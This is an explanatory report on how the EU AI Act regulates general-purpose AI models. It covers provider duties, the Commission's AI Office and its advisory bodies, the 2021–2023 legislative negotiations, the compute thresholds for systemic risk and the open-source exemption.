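# How EU law supervises general-purpose AI models: what providers must do and who enforces it

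## The AI Act, its main terms and the bodies that apply it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states, and it applies to companies anywhere in the world that supply AI to the EU market. In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines the two in one text.

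The Act contains two sets of rules that work on different principles. One set covers AI systems, meaning usable products and services, and bases the duties on how a system is used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores loan applicants, where providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The third covers chatbots and deepfakes, where people have to know that they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. All other systems carry almost no duties. The Commission estimated that this last group made up 85% of AI systems when it prepared its proposal, and it repeats the figure in its published answers to common questions about the Act.

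The other set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which cannot be classified by a single use. Article 3(63) defines them as models with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Large models that generate text or images are typical examples. The Act places duties on the provider of such a model regardless of how anyone later uses it.

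### One model, three customers

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain the articles that follow. *Recital 97* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) distinguishes models from systems. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Suppose a company in California trains a language model and sells access to it to three businesses in Europe. A recruitment-software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the firm will have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. An online shop uses the model for a customer-service chatbot and must make sure shoppers know they are talking to an AI. An email company uses it to filter spam and has to do almost nothing beyond supporting its own staff's understanding of AI. The Californian company has the same duties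 for its model in all three cases.

Each of the three European businesses is a downstream provider, the Act's term for a company that builds an AI system on a model. An employer that buys the ranking tool and uses it to rank job applications is a deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Deployers have some duties under the rules for systems, but the European Commission explains that the rules for models bind only the model's provider.

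If the Californian company also builds its own chatbot on the model, it has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. This holds even if it never sells the model separately, because under Recital 97 a model counts as being on the market once its provider puts its own system built on that model on the market.

The distinction between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews 896 papers and proposes definitions to fill the gap. The distinction causes practical difficulty when a customer retrains a model it has bought, because someone has to decide whether the customer has become a provider too. The Commission currently treats the customer as a provider only if the retraining significantly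 changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

### Providers, and the market that brings them under the law

Under Article 3(3), a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has another party develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies even if a contractor did the training, and it covers free products as well as paid ones.

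"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A company can release a model this way through an online interface that customers' software calls, a software library, a download or a physical copy. An open-source release can also count. The European Commission also treats a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there.

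The rules for models do not cover purely internal use that does neither of these things, nor, under Article 2(8), research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This makes it less clear than the articles alone suggest whether a very capable model that its developer keeps in-house is exempt.

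The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Article 2(1)(a), in Osborne Clarke's text). It therefore binds American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A test based on headquarters would have let a foreign company sell in Paris under lighter rules than its French competitor. Before launching a model in the EU, a provider from outside it must appoint an authorised representative there, whom the authorities can contact in the provider's place. The Act reaches further for AI systems, and can cover a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU if people use its system's output there.

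### Two tiers of duty

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models need not do the first two, or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. A second tier of duties applies to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk based on the amount of computation used to train it. Providers of these models must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against theft and intrusion. Any provider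 can show that it complies by relying on a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means.

### The Commission and its AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and in certain fields also enforces them against companies. For AI it works through the AI Office, which it created by a decision of 24 January 2024, when the Act was still a draft. That decision, available on EUR-Lex, gave the Office the job of developing ways to evaluate the capabilities of general-purpose models.

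The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate legal body, and under Article 3(47) every reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. Besides supervising models, the Office is responsible for getting Europeans to build and use more AI. The Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units: one for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and four for robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI "for Societal Good".

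The Commission's AI Office is fairly small, with more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The size of that unit is probably the better guide to how many people the Commission can assign to examine a model.

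### The advisory bodies

Three bodies advise the Commission, but none can give it orders. One is the AI Board, where each member state has one representative. The AI Office attends without a vote, acts as the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda. The European Commission describes the Board's work as coordinating national authorities, sharing expertise and commenting on draft guidelines and implementing rules. The Board's firmest right concerning models is to be consulted before the AI Office evaluates one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term.

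The Scientific Panel supplies technical knowledge. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 (date from the European Commission press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They must be independent of every AI provider, publish a declaration of interests and take instructions from nobody. Unlike the other advisers, the Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to.

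The Advisory Forum is a much bigger group, and its members may speak for an industry or a cause, whereas the Panel's experts sit as individuals. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia, according to the European Commission's page *AI Advisory Forum*. Five organisations sit on it permanently: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies. On 16 November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent commercial ones.

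### The national authorities, and why models do not answer to them

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on the market comply with the law. Article 70 requires these authorities to act independently and impartially, and to have enough staff who understand AI. Ireland's national regulator, the AI Office of Ireland, is easy to confuse with the Commission's AI Office. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* reports that the Irish government announced the Irish body on 30 July 2026. It serves as Ireland's single point of contact for the Act.

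The Act divides enforcement according to whether a rule applies to a model or a system. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The only exception in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161*, another law firm's copy of the 2024 text, is when the same company provides both the model and the system. The July 2026 amendment widened that exception.

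*Recital 162* of the AI Act gives the official reason for supervising general-purpose models centrally, which is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". In other words, few people know how to examine a frontier model, all of Europe uses the same handful of models, and it would make little sense for 27 authorities to examine each one separately.

Experience with privacy law also supports central enforcement. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that fragmentation among them has slowed enforcement and that critics consider some of them under-resourced and inconsistent. This is a good argument against having 27 supervisors but a weaker one for choosing the Commission, since a single independent EU agency would also avoid the fragmentation.

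For AI systems, a suitable supervisor often exists already. The national authority that supervises a bank also supervises the bank's credit-scoring tool, and the authority that checks medical devices usually also checks the AI inside them. These authorities know their sector, which matters more here than knowing how the underlying model was trained.

The two levels still have to work together. Suppose a national authority finds in 2028 that the recruitment firm's tool marks down older applicants, and suspects the Californian company's model is the cause. The authority can order the recruitment firm to fix or withdraw the tool. It cannot enforce the model duties against the Californian company, but under Article 88(2) it can ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs this to do its own work.

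### When the rules apply

The dates below follow Articles 111 to 113 in Osborne Clarke's text. The July 2026 amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems, so older guides often give earlier ones.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on providers of general-purpose models apply |
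| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; the openness rules for chatbots and deepfakes apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply |
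| 2 August 2028 | The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products apply; the Commission must by now have reported on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of models had legal duties, but the Commission could not yet investigate them, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission planned to spend that year on technical exchanges with providers, and to treat those that had not yet fully implemented the code of practice as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

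Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline can also cover products that look new, because the European Commission counts every version that a provider derives from the same large initial training run as one model. A version released under a new name in late 2026 may therefore qualify, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because the answer can depend on training details that the company has not published.

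## 2021 to 2023: how general-purpose models entered the draft law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The stated aim of the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) was to "address risks of specific uses of AI", and it sorted those uses into the four risk levels that the Act still has. The rules for models came later, from the EU's two legislators: the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states sit. Each wrote its own version of the law before they negotiated a common text in 2023.

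### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission had modelled its draft on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and the safety requirements follow from that purpose. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that this works well for a toaster or a toy. But a large language model has no single purpose, and its developer cannot foresee most of what customers will build with it. Under the draft, regulators would have had nothing to classify until somebody turned the model into a product for a listed use. The draft's omission of general-purpose models is understandable, since the Commission prepared it around 2019 and 2020, when such models were still niche.

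Under the 2021 draft, the legal burden would have fallen on the model provider's customers. The recruitment-software firm whose ranking tool runs on the Californian company's model, for example, would alone have been responsible for the tool as a high-risk system. It would have answered for training data it had never seen and design choices it had no part in, and risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Californian company would have had no duties for the model, not even to explain to the firm how the model worked.

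If a model had only one such customer, the two companies could perhaps have settled this in their contract. With thousands of customers, each would have had to examine the same model, mostly without the necessary access or skill, and nobody would have had a duty to fix faults in the model itself.

### The Council's version, settled just before ChatGPT

The member states' governments saw the problem fairly early. France chaired the Council's work in the first half of 2022, and in May it circulated a draft article on "general purpose AI systems". The Czech Republic took over in July and revised the text several times. The member states' representatives unanimously backed the final version, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November,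 after the representatives had backed the text, so it cannot have influenced the Council's wording much.

Under Article 4b, the main provision, a general-purpose system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI if customers might use it for a high-risk purpose or build it into a high-risk product. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under the control of a committee of member states. The Commission would have had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this, and the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) also called for a consultation and a detailed impact assessment beforehand. The Council chose this route partly so that governments would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

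Providers would have checked their own compliance, kept technical documentation for ten years, and given other companies the information they needed to build high-risk systems. Article 4c would have exempted a provider from all of these duties if it excluded every high-risk use in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse would have had to act against it. Because any employer can ask a chatbot to rank CVs, this test would probably have led to long arguments about what the chatbot's provider had reason to expect.

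The duties in Article 4b were also based on the list of high-risk uses and did not cover dangers outside that list, such as a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack.

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected even to this. It argued that broad rules for general-purpose systems went against "the logic of the risk-based approach" and would prevent Europe from using such systems in high-risk areas. Companies and governments repeated the argument about the risk-based approach throughout the following year.

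### ChatGPT and Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament had not yet voted when ChatGPT appeared, so its members could still respond. They might have covered general-purpose AI anyway, since the Council already had, but the events of that winter strongly influenced the form their rules took. Within months, technology companies were announcing new models almost weekly, and well-known AI researchers were signing open letters calling for a moratorium. *A law for foundation models* describes Parliament's new article as the product of "a first brainstorming" at the end of its internal negotiations.

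On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its biggest change from the Council's version was to regulate the model itself, before anyone had built it into a product. Parliament used the term "foundation model" and defined it as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. This definition is close to one from Stanford University.

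Article 28b set out what the provider of any such model had to do before releasing it:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts
- use only datasets whose sources and possible biases it had examined
- test the model throughout development, and reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability and cybersecurity
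- design the model to use less energy, once technical standards for this existed
- write documentation that downstream companies could use to meet their own duties
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, had additional duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises these as disclosing that content came from an AI, building in safeguards against illegal content, and publishing a detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Council's articles on general-purpose systems contained no comparable duties.

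Article 28b's weakest point was that it made no exception for small developers or open-source models. A university group releasing a modest model would have had the same duties as OpenAI, which had far more money and staff to meet them. *A law for foundation models* proposed limiting the article to "systemic foundation models", which the Commission would designate based on measures such as the money invested, the computation used in training and the number of downloads. The idea came from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

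The large developers disliked both approaches. In September, Microsoft (2023) told the negotiators that risks depend mostly on context and use, and that a model's provider should only have to deal with what it can reasonably address during design and development. In October, Google (2023) argued against tiers, predicting that thresholds based on size, user numbers, computation or data would fail to identify risk and would create loopholes. These are all indirect measures of risk, which supports Google's objection. But without tiers, the law has to treat every model alike, which leads either back to the problem with Article 28b or to very light duties for everyone.

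### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

By the autumn, Parliament and Spain, then chairing the Council, were discussing a stricter regime for "high-impact" models only. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, testers would try to make a model misbehave before release (red-teaming), and outside auditors would check it afterwards. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest countries, then rejected the two-tier approach outright in a joint paper, which became public through Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) and other press reports.

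In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany argued that the Act should regulate applications and not technology, because the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI systems. They did not want to write "un-tested norms" into law for a technology that was changing quickly, and they wanted European companies to be able to compete in what they called "the global race of AI". The three governments still accepted rules for general-purpose systems, and France's 2022 draft had also covered systems, so France had not entirely reversed its position.

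For models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", based on principles that the G7 countries were developing. Developers would have to produce a model card, which would describe what a model can do, its limits, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report suspected breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up a system of sanctions if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, but it would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact.

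The three governments weakened their argument about applications by asking developers for bias studies and red-teaming results, which makes sense only if developers know things about a model's risks that their customers do not. Their worry about untested rules was more reasonable, because in late 2023 nobody had much experience regulating these models, and Article 28b required "appropriate levels" of interpretability without any agreed way to measure it.

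Verfassungsblog attributed the three governments' position to pressure from two European developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. It dismissed the governments' plan as lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check or enforce, and reported that AI experts had sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the governments' paper provided for a body that could check model cards and called for suspected violations to be made public. But the criticism was right about sanctions, since a developer that published a poor model card would have faced no penalty until the EU had observed repeated breaches, studied them and created a new system of sanctions.

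Industry associations wanted the negotiators to consider European companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement of 23 November, noted that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% by 2030. But that figure covers companies that use AI, many of which stood to gain from rules requiring model developers to share information.

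Spain's state secretary for digitalisation, Carme Artigas, said negotiators should be open to changing the rules for foundation models as long as they kept the transparency requirements, according to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023). Parliament's negotiators had a mandate for binding duties in the law itself. The compromise Spain proposed to the other governments a week later kept such duties for every model.

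### The two-tier compromise of December 2023

Spain's draft of 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and divided the duties into two tiers. The tiers and their content were much the same as in the final Act.

The draft put a model in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider whose model met either threshold could still argue that the model posed no systemic risk.

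The three governments had wanted a code of conduct to replace detailed legal duties. Spain's draft, like the final Act, put the duties in the law and kept codes as just one way for a provider to show that it met them.

Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future ‘European Artificial Intelligence Office’*. The final Act sets the computing threshold at 10^25 FLOP, ten times lower than in Spain's draft, which brings more models into the upper tier. But it requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk, whereas the draft required them for every model, and it moves the duty to mark AI-generated output from models to systems.

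Parliament gave up much of Article 28b. For most providers, it dropped the duties to reduce risks to democracy and the environment, run a quality management system and register their models. Open-source developers are also exempt from some of the remaining duties. Parliament kept some binding obligations, including the documentation for downstream companies and the public summary of training data. The summary now covers all training content, not only copyrighted works.

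The Council gave up Article 4b. Spain's draft still contained a version of it, but the final Act has no special regime that applies high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, so governments lost the final say they had reserved for themselves. They also conceded on how to update the computing threshold. Spain had intended to insist on implementing acts, which involve the member states more closely, but the final Act uses delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

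France, Germany and Italy got neither of their firmest demands, since the Act has both two tiers and fines. They did get a large role for codes, and documentation duties similar to the model cards they had proposed. A footnote in Spain's draft asked for a recital about using model cards to comply. The year between August 2025 and August 2026, when providers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them, also somewhat resembles the observation period the three governments had asked for. All three accepted the result, and the member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Parliament later passed it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

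### From national authorities to an office inside the Commission

The choice of supervisor changed along with the rules. In 2021 the Commission wanted national authorities to enforce the whole Act. Each member state would designate its authorities under Article 59, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would advise the Commission under Article 56, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft had no rules on models, and no EU body would have examined them.

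The Council kept this structure in 2022 but gave the Board more autonomy and more tasks. It also planned a central pool of independent experts and at least one EU testing facility, which national authorities could call on for technical advice.

Parliament went further in June 2023 and replaced the Board with an AI Office. This would have been an independent EU body in Brussels, accountable to Parliament and the Council. It would have had legal personality, so it could have signed contracts, employed staff and gone to court in its own name. Its powers would have been modest: advising national authorities, monitoring how they applied the Act, mediating in their disputes and coordinating joint investigations. The national authorities would have remained the enforcers, and they could have requested access to foundation models, as GALA (2023), an alliance of law firms, explained.

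Spain's November draft was the first Council text to propose an EU-level enforcer for models. Spain argued that the new rules for models needed "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", while national authorities could continue to supervise AI systems. The draft would give the Commission exclusive power over model providers, including the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The AI Office would do this work within the Commission, which Spain considered the most effective use of resources. Many provisions name the enforcer as "[Commission/AI Office]", apparently because the drafters had not settled which name to use.

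The Board returned as a forum for the member states. The Office kept the name Parliament had given it, but not the independence and legal personality Parliament had proposed. In exchange, it received a direct role in investigating model providers, which Parliament's version lacked.

The Commission created the Office in January 2024 so that preparations for the Act could begin as soon as possible. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the department responsible for digital policy, and makes it subject to that department's annual management plan. Its first officials were to come from the department's existing staff, and its operating money from the EU's Digital Europe funding programme. The Office investigates possible infringements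 and helps prepare decisions, which the Commission takes. The decision establishing the Office took effect on 21 February 2024, more than five months before the Act entered into force.

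## 2024 and 2025: which models are covered and which count as posing systemic risk

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defined general-purpose models without a numerical threshold. It set one only for systemic risk, which it presumes when a model's training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The definition could leave a company with a mid-sized image generator unsure whether it had any duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave more detail on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the law differently takes a risk.

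### What makes a model general-purpose

The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP of computation (compute) and it can generate language (text, code or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these criteria instead of listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do.

The number is based on recital 98 of the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, and were trained on a large amount of data. The guidelines estimate the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size, and the estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because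 it decided that several of its original examples, research models from universities and non-profits, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

The threshold is only an indication, and a model's actual range of abilities can override it in either direction. The guidelines work through examples such as these:

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^23 with the right kind of output? | General-purpose model? |
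|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Model that only makes songs, including sung lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Model that only plays chess | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Model that only simulates weather | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Language model with a narrow range of abilities | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |

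The song-making model meets the criterion because it generates language, but it is not general-purpose because it can do only one kind of task. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs proteins would fall outside these rules, however dangerous its designs, because only general-purpose models can count as posing systemic risk. This gap may not be large yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found no biology models above 10^25 FLOP in a survey whose newest entries date from mid-2025.

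### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models" (Article 3(64)).

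This means the Commission does not tie the upper tier to a fixed level of ability, and it expects the required level to rise as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023, but a new model that only matched it would not be among them today.

Comparing capabilities is difficult and requires a model that already exists. Article 51(2) therefore presumes high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can work out how much compute training will take before it begins.

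### Estimating training compute

For the usual kind of large language model, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the model, which gives the factor of 6.

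Two of Meta's models fall on either side of the threshold. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is well above the threshold for general-purpose models and somewhat below the one for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

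This is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. Meta used about the same amount of data for both models, so almost all of the difference comes from model size. Epoch AI arrives at the same totals.

A provider can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the European Commission assumes that an H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

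As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model and not publicly available. If a company generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating publicly available synthetic data.

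Providers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. So a provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25, and conclude that it had nothing to report. The guidelines address this by telling providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, including after release.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

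A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a big training run well in advance, so the deadline will often fall before training is complete, and sometimes before it starts. In the notification, the provider has to estimate the training compute to two significant figures and explain how it reached the estimate.

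The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It will usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced, citing benchmark results or forecasts. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and the decision as largely discretionary. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider just above the threshold has a better chance.

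Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rely on added safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could escape the duty to assess and reduce risks by promising to reduce them.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it see the case file and respond. The provider must comply with the duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

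These rules work poorly for unusually efficient models. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best in the world. Under Article 51(1), the model has high-impact capabilities and immediately belongs in the upper tier. But according to a footnote in the guidelines, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of another company's systemic-risk model. This company would therefore have the safety duties but no duty to notify. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the duty more broadly, with providers expected to notify when they know they are developing "one of the most advanced models". That rule is more sensible but hard to reconcile with the footnote.

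### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model and did not, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model had high-impact capabilities, not from the date of the decision.

It can also designate a model that has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if the model used less than 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for this:

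- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark and evaluation results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach, including its numbers of business users and end users

The European Commission cites several of these criteria as examples in its Q&A on general-purpose models. The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In Spain's November 2023 draft, that number alone was enough to put a model in the upper tier, but it is now one criterion among several.

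The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A provider designated under Annex XIII must comply with the duties from the day it learns of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission has had the power to make all these classification decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could investigate or fine providers under the rules for models.

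### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is indicative.

If a company retrains all of Llama 3.1 405B, P is the same in both calculations, so only the amount of data differs. The company would become a provider if it used more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion Meta used. If the recruitment-software firm retrained the model on ten billion tokens of job applications, it would use about 1/500 of the data needed to become a provider.

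Many customers cannot apply the rule this way, because the original provider keeps its training compute secret. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original model actually took 10^26 FLOP to train, the provider's secrecy leaves the customer with a threshold ten times lower than the normal rule would set. Customers who retrain a model through the provider's online interface may not count as the modifier, since control over the model's weights (its learned parameters) is an important factor under the guidelines.

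The new provider's basic duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one also counts as posing it, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's compute, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The rule protects small companies well, but it is a poor guide to changes in risk. Someone can retrain a downloadable model to ignore its safety training using a tiny fraction of the original compute. In principle, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because what matters is whether systemic risk changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* does not mention this and says that developers become providers "specifically when" they use more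 than a third of the original compute.

A company can also become a provider without changing the model. Some developers outside the EU state clearly in their terms that their models are not for the EU market. If a European firm builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the guidelines treat the firm as the model's provider.

### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts open-source providers from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative because anyone can inspect an open model. They must still meet the duties on copyright and on the public summary of training content, because publishing a model reveals little about its training data.

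To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.

Many models that people call open source fail the first condition. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a separate licence above 700 million monthly users. The same licence covers the smaller Llama 3.1 models, so Meta has to write the full documentation even for those below 10^25 FLOP.

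The European Commission also interprets charging broadly. A provider loses the exemption if the model is available only on the provider's own website, where people must pay or see advertisements. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data as a condition of access, unless it uses the data only for the model's security. A provider can sell optional support or a premium version and keep the exemption.

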